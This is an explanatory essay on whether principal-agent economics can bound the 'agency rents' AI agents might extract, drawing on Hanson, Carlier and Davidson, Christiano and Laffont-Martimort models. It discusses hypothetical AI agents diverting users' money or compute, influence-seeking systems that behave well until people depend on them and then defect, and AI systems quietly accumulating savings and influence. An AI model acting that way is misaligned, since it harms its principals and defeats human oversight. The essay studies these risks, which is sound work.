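# Agency rents of AI agents: what principal-agent models can and cannot say about their size

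## The dispute over AI agents and the principal-agent model

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal for someone by taking actions itself, such as searching the web, placing orders, and writing and running code. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) borrows an example from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Suppose the agent succeeds. The user has not watched the work and could not have followed most of it, and the agent may have spent some of the money, or some of the computing time the user was paying for, on something the user never asked for. This is called *diversion*. How much of the value of delegated work could an AI agent keep for itself, by diversion or other means? Do economists, who have modelled human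 agents since the 1970s, already know the answer?

Economists model delegation as a relationship between a *principal*, who assigns a task and bears the result, and an *agent*, human or AI, who carries it out. The agent's *agency rent* is roughly what it gains beyond the least it would have accepted. In 2019 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used principal-agent research to argue against the fear that capable AI agents would take so much that people end up worse off. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that little follows from the existing models in either direction. Both sides were arguing about a particular mathematical set-up, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing it.

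### How the model works

The *surplus* of a task is the value it produces minus the real cost of doing it, and a party's *outside option* is what it gets if there is no deal. Take a task that either succeeds, which is worth *V* to the principal, or fails, which is worth nothing. The agent can work hard at a cost *c* to itself, or shirk at no cost. Hard work succeeds with probability *p*, shirking with a lower probability *q*. Both parties care only about their average gain. Events then run in this order:

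1. The principal offers a payment rule: *w* after a success, *f* after a failure.
2. The agent accepts or declines. If it declines, each party falls back on its outside option; the agent's is worth *u*.
3. An agent that has accepted works or shirks, and the principal cannot see which.
4. The task succeeds or fails. Both parties see that much, and the principal pays according to the rule.

If the principal wants hard work, her rule has to pass two tests. The agent must do at least as well as its outside option, which is the *participation constraint*:

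*pw* + (1 − *p*)*f* − *c* ≥ *u*

It must also prefer the action the principal wants, which is the *incentive constraint*:

*pw* + (1 − *p*)*f* − *c* ≥ *qw* + (1 − *q*)*f*, or more simply (*p* − *q*)(*w* − *f*) ≥ *c*

In words, the gap between the two payments, multiplied by the increase in the chance of success from hard work, has to cover the cost of that work. A flat wage makes *w* and *f* equal, so the left side is zero and the agent shirks. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a gold mine whose owner sees what the miner finds but not how hard he digs. The miner idles on a fixed wage but works if the bonus for finding gold is large enough. Among the rules that pass both tests, the principal picks the one with the highest average payoff to her, *p*(*V* − *w*) − (1 − *p*)*f*, and she hires only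 if that payoff is at least as good as her outside option.

Economists call a hidden action of this kind *moral hazard*. If the principal could see the action, she would not need the incentive constraint, because she could pay only for hard work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe the ideal as a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Many models add *limited liability*, which means that no one can make the agent pay the principal, so neither *w* nor *f* can be negative.

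In the other main family of models, which economists call *adverse selection*, the agent knows something about itself or the task that the principal does not. Suppose each unit of work costs the agent either a low or a high amount *k*, and only the agent knows which. The principal offers a menu of contracts, each specifying a quantity of work *x* and a payment *t*, and the agent picks the one with the largest *t* − *kx*. The participation constraint must now hold for both types of agent. The incentive constraint requires each type to prefer the contract meant for it, since otherwise a low-cost agent will pass itself off as a high-cost one to get the better price. Both sorts of concealment have plausible counterparts in AI systems. Rauba and colleagues point to text that a subordinate model has read and its supervisor has not, parameters that people struggle to interpret, and reasoning that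 the model does not show.

Some surplus may be lost to everyone under these constraints, for instance when a principal accepts shirking even though hard work would have created more surplus. This is the *agency loss*, which is different from the surplus the agent receives.

### Christiano's two scenarios

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want), started the dispute in March 2019 with *What failure looks like* (Christiano 2019). It does not use a principal-agent model. It describes two failures that he thought more realistic than the familiar picture of a malicious system that surprises its makers and seizes power.

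One of Christiano's scenarios concerns goals that people can measure. Machine learning does well at these because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep what works. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise an investor's wealth on paper than her effective control over resources. Christiano expected AI to widen this gap between what is measured and what people want. Companies would go on raising profit, the measurable stand-in for value to customers, but increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who wanted their money to change something in the world would have advisers skilled at persuading them that it had. People could correct the measures for a while, but as the system grew more complex, the corrections would themselves need trial and error against some measurable target, and human intentions would lose influence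 over where society was heading. He added that people really would be getting richer for a while, a remark that later mattered to how his critics interpreted him.

The other failure concerns systems that seek influence. Training searches through many possible policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would score well too, since doing the task well is a good way to gain influence, and giving more responsibility to systems that seem harmless would only reward seeming harmless. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such policies, though he found it very plausible that it would do so by default. The systems would make themselves useful until people depended on them too heavily to recover from many of them failing at once, and would then have no further reason to behave well. One of his smaller examples is an automated corporation that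 takes the money and runs. That looks much like an agency problem, and Christiano likened the early stages of the first failure to principal-agent problems in human institutions. He did not say how large a share the AI systems would take.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, treated the whole story as one about agency. On his reading, Christiano feared that more capable AIs would collect so much more in rents, and that people would lose so much more through failures of delegation, that people would end up worse off than before, and catastrophically so. Hanson set this apart from an older worry, that AIs who earn an income could save it and come to own most capital. (Christiano's own later account of his concern put him closer to the older worry than Hanson had supposed.)

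Hanson began his answer to the fear, as he read it, by presuming that when people do twice as much through agents and get about twice the value, they plausibly lose about twice as much to imperfect delegation, and the agents gain about twice as much in rents. Let *S* be the surplus that perfect delegation would yield, *R* the rent and *L* the agency loss. With outside options at zero, the principal keeps *S* − *R* − *L*. If *R* and *L* stay fixed fractions of *S*, the amount she keeps grows with *S*. Better agents would leave her worse off only if *R* + *L* grew by more than the entire increase in *S*. That condition is demanding, which gives the presumption some force. Hanson called proportional scaling easy to believe, but he cited no particular result for it.

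The standard model gives another reason for calm, which Hanson did not use. A principal who knows what her agent might be able to do, and how likely each possibility is, never hires at an expected loss, because she can always keep her outside option. She loses this protection if she is wrong about what the agent can do, or if the spread of AI agents worsens her outside option.

Hanson next considered the agent's intelligence. He listed several factors that economists have found make agency harder: actions and information that neither the principal nor rival agents can see, noisy results, impatience, risk aversion, and agents who are hard to replace or who coordinate easily with one another. Greater intelligence in the agent, all else equal, is not among the factors economists have found, although this may only mean that few have looked. He added that the usual models assume agents who reason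 without error, which makes them in effect infinitely smart, yet the rents and failures in those models are typically modest. If flawless reasoning in an agent were enough to ruin a principal, one would expect to see that in these models.

Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child does worse, on average, by choosing a more capable agent or having a more capable pool to choose from, and he suspected that the child does better.

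Hanson concluded that anyone who thinks AI departs radically from the agency relations economists have studied needs to argue for that view, not that AI agents are safe. He noted that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent". That number measures how much economists have written about delegation, but not how many of those papers have a principal who understands less than her agent, which is the case in dispute. In September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he repeated that he knew of nothing in this work to suggest that smart agents make the problem worse. He also said that Christiano's answer had baffled him because, as he recalled it, Christiano had denied that he was describing an agency problem, which Hanson had taken to be the whole point.

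### The replies

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong (2019), another writer on AI risk, responded to the hypothetical child monarch with historical cases. Richard III deposed the young Edward V, whose protector he was, and in the kingdom of Ayutthaya the main administrator deposed the ten-year-old Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study delegation in places where strong institutions punish the worst betrayals, and that Hanson's argument works only if institutions or rivals will also punish such betrayals by powerful AI agents. A reader objected that the examples suffer from selection bias, and that a better test would be whether advisers depose child monarchs more often than adult ones. The objection is fair about the historical evidence, but it doesn't refute Armstrong's point about punishment.

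The fullest reply was Carlier and Davidson's *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (February 2020). They searched for models that resemble the AI case and consulted several economists. They named five difficulties, from most to least serious: the models rarely pair a weak principal with a more capable agent; their conclusions are sensitive to their assumptions; agency rents are too narrow a measure of what could go wrong; most models assume enforceable contracts; and most assume that agents work because someone pays them. Even with help from contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and they found none on AI agents extracting rents. Another reader complained, reasonably, that they had not described how they searched, so their findings are best read as what two people found in early 2020 after looking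 hard and asking specialists.

Carlier and Davidson also considered a scenario that Hanson's post did not address, in which a very capable system pursues a simple goal in a way its designers never foresaw. Economists call this *unawareness*: the principal does not know that some action is available to the agent. In the set-up above, she knows every available action but does not see which one the agent takes. Carlier and Davidson gave the economist Daniel Garrett an example, loosely remembered from a book by Stuart Russell, about an AI system that controls the climate, and Garrett recast it as an agency model. A principal rewards an AI agent for reducing carbon dioxide and believes that carbon sequestration is the only way to do it, but the agent can also use a chemical reaction that indirectly kills everyone. The model is easy to write down, and Garrett thought economists might give such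 cases little attention because the conclusion is so immediate. Modest rents in models that assume there is no unawareness are therefore no evidence that unawareness will be rare with AI.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never called the agency literature strong evidence against very large rents, as Carlier and Davidson had written. He said he had only placed the burden of argument on those who think the AI case is radically different. He dismissed the complaint that the models are brittle and limited, saying critics can make it about theory in any field. He also thought models of unawareness were worth building even where the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions, as they do with supply and demand. Carlier and Davidson replied that they did not object to economic theory, only to inferring much about AI from models of other situations.

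Hanson's protest is accurate about what he wrote, but it helps his case less than it might seem to. Putting the burden on one side because of what economists have learned about human agents assumes that human agents are a fair guide to artificial ones, which Carlier and Davidson denied. Both sides wanted new agency models, though they disagreed about whether models of unawareness would teach anyone much. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote in 2020 that Carlier and Davidson had largely persuaded him, but that there was more thinking to do. He had commented on their draft, so he was not entirely an outsider.

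Lawyers and computer scientists have applied the principal-agent model to the AI agents now in use. Kolt draws on the economic theory and the common law of agency, and doubts that incentive design, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed. Rauba and colleagues want their field to treat any system as a principal-agent problem if one model delegates subtasks to others, the models have different information, and their goals may conflict.

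## What an agency rent is and which losses it leaves out

Hanson, Carlier and Davidson argued about how large agency rents would be, but they did not always mean the same quantity by the term. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson used it for the extra income an agent can earn when the principal and rival agents cannot see everything the agent knows and does. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* calls agency rents a measure of how much the principal loses from failure. An agent's gain usually differs from its principal's loss, and some of the dispute depends on which one is meant.

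### Pay, rent and loss

An agency rent is what the agent gets out of the relationship, minus what the work costs it, minus its outside option. In the notation of the hidden-action model, an agent that works hard has an average rent of

*pw* + (1 − *p*)*f* − *c* − *u*

and an agent that shirks has an average rent of

*qw* + (1 − *q*)*f* − *u*

The participation constraint is just the requirement that this number not be negative.

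Most of an agent's pay is usually not rent. Suppose a freelance bookkeeper charges $1,000 for a job, puts $600 worth of time and software into it, and could have made $350 after costs from another client. Her rent is $50. Hanson made the same distinction, arguing that anyone who hires an agent has to pay for the real resources it uses, and that rents are added to that. AI agents use chips and electricity, so a large bill for running one isn't evidence of a large rent.

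Hanson also separated rents from what he called agency failure, in which the principal gets less of what she wants even though the agent earns no more. This is close to what the field calls agency loss. The classic account, Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), adds up three costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding, and a residual loss from decisions that still differ from the ones that would serve the principal best. TheoryHub's *Agency costs*, a reference page for researchers, gives the same sum. Monitoring here means any effort to control the agent, including budget limits and operating rules. Bonding means spending by the agent to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or will compensate her if it does. For example, managers hire independent auditors to vouch for their accounts, and a developer might pay an outside firm to test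 its AI agent before selling it.

Jensen and Meckling's main example shows how delegation can destroy value without the agent profiting from it. A man owns and runs a company, then sells half the shares and stays on as manager. A dollar of company money spent on a nicer office used to cost him a dollar. Now it costs him 50 cents, so he spends more on such things. To put invented figures on it, let the company be worth $10 million before the sale and let the extra perquisites cost it $1 million. The manager enjoys them as much as he would enjoy $700,000 in cash. (The value to him has to lie between $500,000 and $1 million. He already had every perquisite that was worth its full price to him, and he stops buying when another dollar's worth gives him only 50 cents of enjoyment.)

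If the buyers foresee this, they pay $4.5 million for half of a $9 million company. The manager ends up with $4.5 million in cash and shares worth the same amount, so he bears the entire fall in the company's value. Jensen and Meckling prove that this holds whatever fraction he sells, provided the buyers' expectations are right on average. Even after counting his enjoyment of the perquisites, he is $300,000 worse off. He may still want to sell if he has a good enough use for the cash.

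If the buyers are instead naive, they pay $5 million for their half, receive shares worth $4.5 million and lose $500,000. The manager ends up with $9.5 million plus perquisites worth $700,000 to him, $200,000 more than he started with. Of the buyers' $500,000 loss, $200,000 is the manager's rent and $300,000 is a loss that nobody receives. The manager takes the same perquisites in both cases, and whether he earns a rent from them depends on what the buyers expected when they agreed on the price.

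The example also shows why Jensen and Meckling's agency costs do not quite match agency loss. They call the $1 million fall in value the gross agency cost and the manager's own loss of $300,000 the net agency cost. Only the net cost is surplus that nobody receives, because the manager enjoys the other $700,000.

If *R* is the rent and *L* is the agency loss, imperfect delegation leaves the principal worse off by *R* + *L*. The rent alone measures how much worse off she is only if nothing is destroyed, for instance when she gets exactly the work she wanted but overpays for it. Economists generally treat the rent as something agents want. In the model in *Endogenous Agency Problems and the Dynamics of Rents* (Biais and Landier 2020), agents choose to acquire complex skills because more complex tasks generate larger rents. They would have no reason to do so if the rent were only a loss to the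 principal. Carlier and Davidson also warn later that a bad outcome need not mean a high rent.

An agent can also earn more than its outside option because it has no rivals. In a comment on Carlier and Davidson's essay, Wei Dai asked why competition among agents would not eliminate agency rents. He suggested that rents that survive only because agents lack competition look more like monopoly rents. Davidson replied that competition between firms removes monopoly rents, while competition between workers removes agency rents. Another reader objected that a firm can be its customers' agent, and that an agent without rivals would do better than its outside option even if the principal could monitor it perfectly.

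The objection is correct, and Davidson's distinction does not resolve it. A better test is to hold the number of rivals fixed and ask what the agent would earn if the principal could see everything. Suppose the only supplier of some AI agent charges $50 a month for a service that costs it $10, and its customers can check every line of the work. The $40 is monopoly rent. If customers could not check the work, anything more the supplier earned as a result would be agency rent. The standard set-up avoids this complication because the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. An agent she can fully observe therefore gets exactly its outside option, and any gain above that must come from what she cannot see.

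### Shirking, spoiled work, savings and padded bills

Suppose a principal wrongly believes that she will be able to tell whether an agent has worked, so she offers a flat payment of *u* + *c*, just enough to make hard work acceptable. The agent takes the payment and shirks. It saves the cost of working, so its rent is *c*. The principal's average result falls by (*p* − *q*)*V*, of which (*p* − *q*)*V* − *c* goes to no one. If hard work would have added $500 of value and cost the agent $50, the rent is $50 and the agency loss is $450. The rent is only a tenth of the $500 that the principal loses. If she had foreseen the shirking, she would have paid only *u* and the rent would have been zero, but the $450 would still have been lost.

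An agent that spoils the work and gains nothing by it earns no rent, however bad the damage. Carlier and Davidson say that agency rents would be very high if a capable system did something its designers never foresaw. In the scenario they describe, the principal ends up much worse off. They also suppose that the agent benefits greatly, but nothing in the scenario requires that. In an example they quote from Stuart Russell's book, a machine instructed to counter ocean acidification finds a catalyst that does it very fast, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and people slowly suffocate. The machine gains whatever meeting its target is worth to it, which could be very little, and almost all of the harm would then be loss rather than rent.

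Most of that loss would also fall on people who had delegated nothing. Carlier and Davidson note this limitation and add a case in which the principal makes no mistake. In wartime, for example, she might accept a known risk of catastrophe because the expected advantage to her is worth it, although humanity as a whole is worse off. Economists would call the harm to everyone else an externality and study it with other tools. Predictive policing is a less dramatic case of the same kind. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points to systems trained on biased arrest records, where the communities most affected have the least chance to correct the system. If the police department gets the predictions it asked for at a fair price, its rent and loss are both zero by its own reckoning. LaCroix would count the affected people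 as principals too, so their losses would be included. The size of an agency loss therefore depends on whose interests are counted in the surplus.

Carlier and Davidson say that agency rents do not capture the harm done by an agent who buys a gun with her earnings and later shoots the principal. The money need not even have been rent, because an ordinary wage can also buy a gun. Carlier and Davidson suggest that military security may offer closer parallels than the usual agency models, and they mention leaders assassinated by their own guards. A guard may earn no more than he could elsewhere and still be in a position to kill the person he protects. Evidence that AI agents earn small rents would therefore not show that delegating to them is safe.

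When a bill is padded, the provider collects the rent and the AI system gains nothing. Providers commonly charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Suppose a provider's agent produces $2 worth of needless tokens that cost the provider 50 cents to compute. The customer loses $2, the provider gains $1.50, and 50 cents' worth of electricity and chip time is wasted. If the provider instead bills $2 for tokens the model never produced, it gains the full $2 and nothing is wasted. If customers expect padding and providers compete hard enough, the price per token will fall until the extra profit is gone. As with the manager's perquisites, this removes the rent but not the waste from needless tokens.

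### Who receives the rent

A customer who uses an AI agent has usually delegated to a company, which has delegated to software, and something can be lost at each step. Jensen and Meckling observed that agency costs likewise arise at every level of a firm, because a top manager has to rely on vice-presidents whom he cannot fully control and who will use some of the firm's resources for their own ends. They also insisted that a firm is a legal fiction, not an individual. When a developer earns a rent, the money goes to its shareholders, managers or employees. An AI shopping agent that steers customers to its developer's own products may be a serious agency problem for the customers, but it moves wealth from some people to others.

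Hanson and Christiano agree that agency rents are the AI system's own gains, as distinct from its owner's. In remarks that Carlier and Davidson quote, Hanson compared AI systems to slaves. Most of what slaves earned above subsistence went to their owners, and most of the wealth that AI generates could likewise go to the owners of capital. On his account, agency rents are whatever the AI itself gets above subsistence. Christiano said that computers would become rich through rents, not merely by becoming superhuman. A system could therefore do work worth billions and still have no wealth of its own if its owner collected all the proceeds.

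A computer program may be unable to receive a rent. LaCroix holds that an artificial agent has no inherent values, because people program the objective function it optimises. This is partly a claim about where the objectives come from, and it does not imply that a system will hand over every resource it could use. LaCroix accepts that the objectives will often differ from what people want, since no one can specify them completely. But if nothing can be good or bad for the system, then computing time that it diverts to its own projects benefits no one and belongs under agency loss. If the system has interests, or if one only wants to know who controls the computing time, it makes sense to record the diversion as a rent. Christiano's argument depends only on who controls the resources, because people competing with an AI system for them have a problem whether or not the system benefits.

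The outside option is hard to specify for a similar reason. A bookkeeper without this job has another client, but a copy of a language model without this job may not be running at all. If the system is indifferent to whether it runs, its outside option is zero and the rent is whatever it manages to keep. If it has a goal it can pursue only while running, being put to work is already a gain, and the rent is positive before it diverts anything. The system's cost of doing the work is also uncertain, because the owner pays for the electricity.

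Carlier and Davidson list several forms a rent can take. A human worker might get higher wages or more free time. An AI system might save money in a bank account, influence people, or buy and run hardware. Carlier and Davidson think computing power could replace wages in the models without changing much. Some forms of rent last longer than others. Operators switch some AI systems off after each run, and Carlier and Davidson point out that such a system has limited ways to keep a rent for later. If it uses an extra hour of computing on its own project and then stops, it has received a rent but accumulated nothing. To accumulate rents, it would have to leave behind something that later systems will use for the same ends, such as money in an account or a person it has won over.

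Because people will own AI agents, at least at first, Carlier and Davidson suggest studying historical cases of slaves who earned rents. They do not pursue the suggestion, but such cases would be informative because, where the law gives an owner everything a slave has, the slave keeps only what the owner fails to notice or finds it worthwhile to leave. Historians could say how much that amounted to, and whether it ever gave slaves as a group any power. One weakness of the comparison is that a slave goes on living between tasks and knows what he has put aside, which may not be true of an AI system.

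### From rents to influence

After reading Hanson's reply, Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario implied extremely high agency rents, and he said it did not. His concern was that "agency rents make AI systems collectively better off." People, who had been the only superpower, would then have a competitor. He compared this with the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. AI would probably make people richer too. Unless there was a war or a race for scarce resources, they would be worse off only relative to AI systems or to other people who used AI effectively.

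On this account, AI systems earn rents of an ordinary size for the usual reasons: their interests differ from those of the people they work for, and people cannot watch everything they do. The large losses come after the delegated task is over, when AI systems have more influence over the future than people do, or when they use what they have gained to fight. Economists who build agency models work out how much an agent can extract. They do not study what it later does with those gains, so their models could be right about the size of rents and still not cover this part of Christiano's story.

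Carlier and Davidson call Hanson's interpretation reasonable, and say that they too could not tell from the original post that people would be better off in absolute terms as long as there was no conflict. Ben Garfinkel seems to have read the post the same way, because he objected that life has kept getting better since the industrial revolution, even as people have relied on more and more proxies and optimised them harder and harder. That is a fair point against the prediction that optimising for proxies makes people poorer, but it has little force against the clarified claim, which allows people to get richer while their share of influence shrinks.

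Carlier and Davidson admit in a footnote that it was not entirely clear to them why anyone should mind a smaller share of a larger total. They guess that influence is zero-sum and resources are finite, so the share one holds affects the amount one has. This seems right only for some goods. A woman whose income doubles while her rivals' incomes grow tenfold can buy more clothes and better medicine than before, but she will lose land auctions she used to win. Whether she is worse off depends on how much she cares about things whose supply is fixed, and control over the long-term future is presumably one of those.

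A small rent can, in principle, lead to a large share of wealth. Suppose that AI systems take 5% of all income and save the whole of it, while people save 20% of the remaining 95%. Out of every 100 of income, AI systems then save 5 and people save 19, so the AI share of new wealth is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19) ≈ 21%

The 5% is invented, and the result comes mostly from the difference in saving. If AI systems saved 20% of their income, as people do, they would receive only 5% of new wealth. Their share of all wealth would also rise only gradually, because people start out owning everything. With the original saving rates, if existing wealth equals five years' income and income does not grow, AI systems hold about 10% of all wealth after twenty years.

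So far the 5% has included whatever AI systems earn on their savings. Let them instead take 5% of income as rents and earn returns as well. Say that 30% of all income goes to the owners of wealth in proportion to what they own, and that AI systems hold a share *a* of wealth and save all their returns. Their share of new wealth becomes

(0.05 + 0.3*a*) / [0.05 + 0.3*a* + 0.2(0.95 − 0.3*a*)]

At *a* = 0 this is the same 21%. But it rises with *a*, and the AI share of wealth stops growing only where the two are equal, at about 60%. Getting there is slow. On the earlier assumptions about existing wealth and income, the AI share is about a quarter after fifty years. But a constant rent of 5% would eventually give AI systems most of the wealth, if they saved everything and could keep it.

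Both conditions are doubtful. An AI system today cannot own property, so its savings legally belong to someone else, and an owner who finds them can take them. In the simple version of the calculation, if owners find half of each year's AI savings and add them to their own wealth, the AI share of new wealth falls from 21% to about 10%. If they find everything, it falls to zero. If owners instead recover a tenth of all accumulated AI savings each year, those savings stop growing once that tenth equals the yearly rent. They therefore never exceed ten years' rents, or half a year's income for the whole economy. Human wealth keeps growing, so the AI share eventually dwindles. The result depends nearly as much on who gets the rent in the first place. If half of the 5% goes to developers, who save 20% of it like anyone else, the AI share of new wealth is about 11%.

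The sum also treats all AI systems as a single saver. Christiano's claim is about AI systems collectively, and their combined wealth would matter in a conflict if they took the same side, or at least did not take ours. Thousands of systems with small savings and unrelated goals would compete with people differently, and people could perhaps turn some of them against others.

Wealth is also not the same as influence, although most people who worry about this expect the two to stay connected. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues, against the common view, that money will still matter when AI can do nearly all human work. The essay counts factories, data centres and software as capital, along with money. By that definition, an AI system that held computing power would be accumulating capital even without a bank account. Diverted computing time is therefore closer to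 influence than it might seem, but owners can take back a data centre at least as easily as they can empty an account.

Carlier and Davidson conclude that if AI systems can extract little or no rent, we should probably not expect them to have much influence over the future. This may not follow, because an agent often controls far more than it owns. An AI system that manages a pension fund directs billions that belong to other people, and none of this counts as rent while the system follows instructions. If thousands of such systems stopped obeying at once, as in Christiano's second scenario, their power would come from what people had entrusted to them, partly because they had a record of extracting very little rent.

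## Why agents earn rents in the standard models

In the standard set-up, the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. She could offer barely more than the agent's outside option and the agent would still accept, so it is unclear why an agent, such as an AI system, would earn any rents. Wei Dai raised this puzzle in the comments on *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*. The essay had originally said that agents *will* get some rents because interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. Dai asked for a source and pointed to a lecture with a model in which both conditions hold and the agent gets no rent.

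Carlier and Davidson agreed that the sentence was wrong and changed "will" to "could". They also replaced a claim that some rent is inevitable with the weaker claim that the models are consistent with agents extracting some. Wei Dai still wanted to know how imperfect monitoring could produce a rent by itself. Carlier and Davidson replied that a principal with perfect monitoring could write a clause that punishes the agent whenever it shirks, and that a principal who knew the agent's costs could take the whole surplus. They recommended pages 40–53 of the textbook *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort 2001) for the details.

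This answer was incomplete. Perfect monitoring may remove a rent, but it doesn't follow that imperfect monitoring creates one. Wei Dai had asked about monitoring, but the recommended pages, at least in the 2001 draft, are about agents with hidden costs. Laffont and Martimort do have a model of the kind he wanted about a hundred pages later, but it needs the further assumption that the agent has no money to pay the principal.

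### An agent that cannot pay

In a numerical example of the hidden-action model, success is worth *V* = 100 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. Hard work costs the agent *c* = 10 and succeeds with probability *p* = 0.8. Shirking costs nothing and succeeds with probability *q* = 0.4. Both outside options are zero, both parties care only about their average payoffs, and limited liability rules out negative payments.

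The principal wants to buy hard work as cheaply as she can. The incentive constraint requires (*p* − *q*)(*w* − *f*) to be at least *c*. Anything she pays after a failure makes shirking more attractive, so she sets *f* at zero, the lowest figure that limited liability allows. The smallest bonus for success that will make the agent work is then

*w* = *c* / (*p* − *q*) = 10 / 0.4 = 25

The agent collects this bonus 80% of the time, so its average pay is 20. Subtracting the cost of the work gives the rent:

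*pw* − *c* = *qc* / (*p* − *q*) = 10

The surplus is 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, of which the agent gets 10 and the principal 60. (With a bonus of exactly 25 the agent is indifferent between working and shirking. Economists usually assume that it works, since a penny more would settle the matter.)

Because the agent is indifferent between working and shirking, its gain from working, which is the rent, must equal the average bonus it would collect by shirking, a 40% chance of 25. The rent exists because the principal can pay only for success, and shirkers sometimes succeed. If they never did, success would prove that the agent had worked, and the rent would be zero.

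Laffont and Martimort extend the model to tasks with more than two possible results. The principal should then pay only for the result whose probability hard work raises by the largest factor, because that result is the strongest evidence of hard work. It need not be the result she likes best. The rent is again what an agent who shirks could expect to be paid.

These formulas give the smallest rent the principal can leave the agent, and a less well-designed contract leaves more. Laffont and Martimort compare a landlord who can choose any payment rule with one who gives her tenant a fixed share of every harvest, as landlords in poor countries often do. Suppose a harvest is worth either 100 or 20, with the same probabilities and cost of work as before. A landlord who pays only for good harvests leaves the tenant a rent of 10. To get the same work from him with a fixed share, she must give him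 31.25% of every harvest. His rent rises to 16.25 because he is now also paid after a bad harvest.

### Charging the agent for the job

Now suppose the agent has 10 in cash, and the principal charges it 10 for the job while keeping the bonus at 25. The agent still works, because the fee is the same whether it works or not. It pays the fee of 10, bears a cost of 10 from working and receives an average bonus of 20, so its rent is zero and the principal gets the entire surplus of 70. She could get the same result by paying the agent 15 after a success and charging it 10 after a failure.

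An agent with 70 in cash could buy the task. It would pay 70 in advance and keep the 100 if it succeeded, which again leaves it with nothing on average. The principal would not need to give it any incentive, because the agent would bear the full cost of shirking. Laffont and Martimort conclude that moral hazard does no harm if the agent cares only about its average payoff and can afford to lose. An agent that can afford only a small loss gives up that amount of its rent, so with 4 in cash it would keep a rent of 6.

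Agents that dislike risk do not earn a rent either, as long as they can pay. They want extra money for accepting a payment that depends partly on luck, which makes hard work more expensive for the principal. But she can still set the two payments so that the extra money only makes up for the risk, leaving the agent no better off than without the job. This extra money is part of the agency loss, since the principal pays it and nobody gains.

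Either of these models fits Wei Dai's description of the lecture, because in both, interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect, but the agent earns no rent. He had not found a model with limited liability, though such models are common. *Moral Hazard* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016) lists the conflict between incentives and rents under limited liability among the theory's main trade-offs.

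Agency rents can disappear without competition between agents, although Carlier and Davidson wrote in the same exchange that getting rid of them entirely would take something close to perfect competition. An agent with 10 to spare can pay the entry fee, so it earns no rent from a principal who can dictate the terms, even if it has no rivals. Perfect competition also wouldn't be enough to eliminate the rents.

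### Why rivals cannot underbid

Suppose that the agent again has no money, but that the principal could hire any of a thousand identical agents. If one of them offers to do the job for a bonus of 20, she should turn it down. Working hard would raise this agent's average pay by only 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is less than its effort cost of 10, so it would shirk. The principal would end up with 0.4 × 80 = 32 instead of 60. She should turn down any other bonus below 25 for the same reason. The agent might promise to work anyway, but the principal knows that it would do better by breaking the promise once it had the job.

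| Arrangement | What the agent does | Agent's rent | Principal's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 25 | Works | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Entry fee of 10, bonus of 25 | Works | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Bonus of 20 | Shirks | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| No payment | Shirks | 0 | 40 | 40 |

If the rivals had cash, they would bid the entry fee up to 10. Competition fails to remove the rent only because agents without money cannot bid this way.

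Rivals are more useful to the principal when they differ. Carlier and Davidson quote Biais and Landier's suggestion that a principal could auction the task and pick the agent with the smallest incentive problem. For instance, an agent that could do the work at a cost of 6 would need a bonus of only 15, though it would still earn a rent of 6.

Economists know this argument best from the labour market. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, asked why unemployed workers do not bid wages down until everyone has a job. The firms in their model pay a flat wage, catch only some of the workers who shirk, and fire the ones they catch. If a worker could find another job immediately, losing this one would cost him nothing, and he would shirk. Each firm therefore tries to pay more than the going wage to give its workers something to lose. Because all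 firms do this, none ends up paying more than the others, but they hire fewer people at the higher wage, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly for workers.

Economists call a wage of this kind an *efficiency wage*. Suppose effort costs a worker the equivalent of *c* dollars a month, and firms catch shirkers at a monthly rate *d*, so that a shirker lasts 1/*d* months on average. Shirking saves him *c* a month until the firm catches him, so he will work only if the wage makes the job worth at least *c*/*d* more to him than unemployment. This difference in value is his rent. If effort costs him the equivalent of $1,000 a month and a shirker lasts ten months on average, the rent must be at least $10,000.

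The monthly wage that provides this rent depends on how quickly he could find another job. Write *b* for unemployment benefit, *a* for the monthly rate at which the unemployed find work, *s* for the rate at which jobs end for other reasons, and *r* for the interest rate. The lowest wage that prevents shirking is

*b* + *c* + *c*(*a* + *s* + *r*) / *d*

Suppose that there is no unemployment benefit, that jobs last 50 months on average, and that the interest rate is 0.5% a month. If unemployed workers take four months on average to find work, firms have to pay $3,750 a month. If they take two months, firms have to pay $6,250. As unemployment approaches zero, the required wage grows without limit, so full employment is impossible in this model.

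An unemployed worker would gladly take a job for less than the going wage, but, as Shapiro and Stiglitz put it, he cannot credibly promise not to shirk at a lower one. The rival who offered to work for a bonus of 20 is in the same position.

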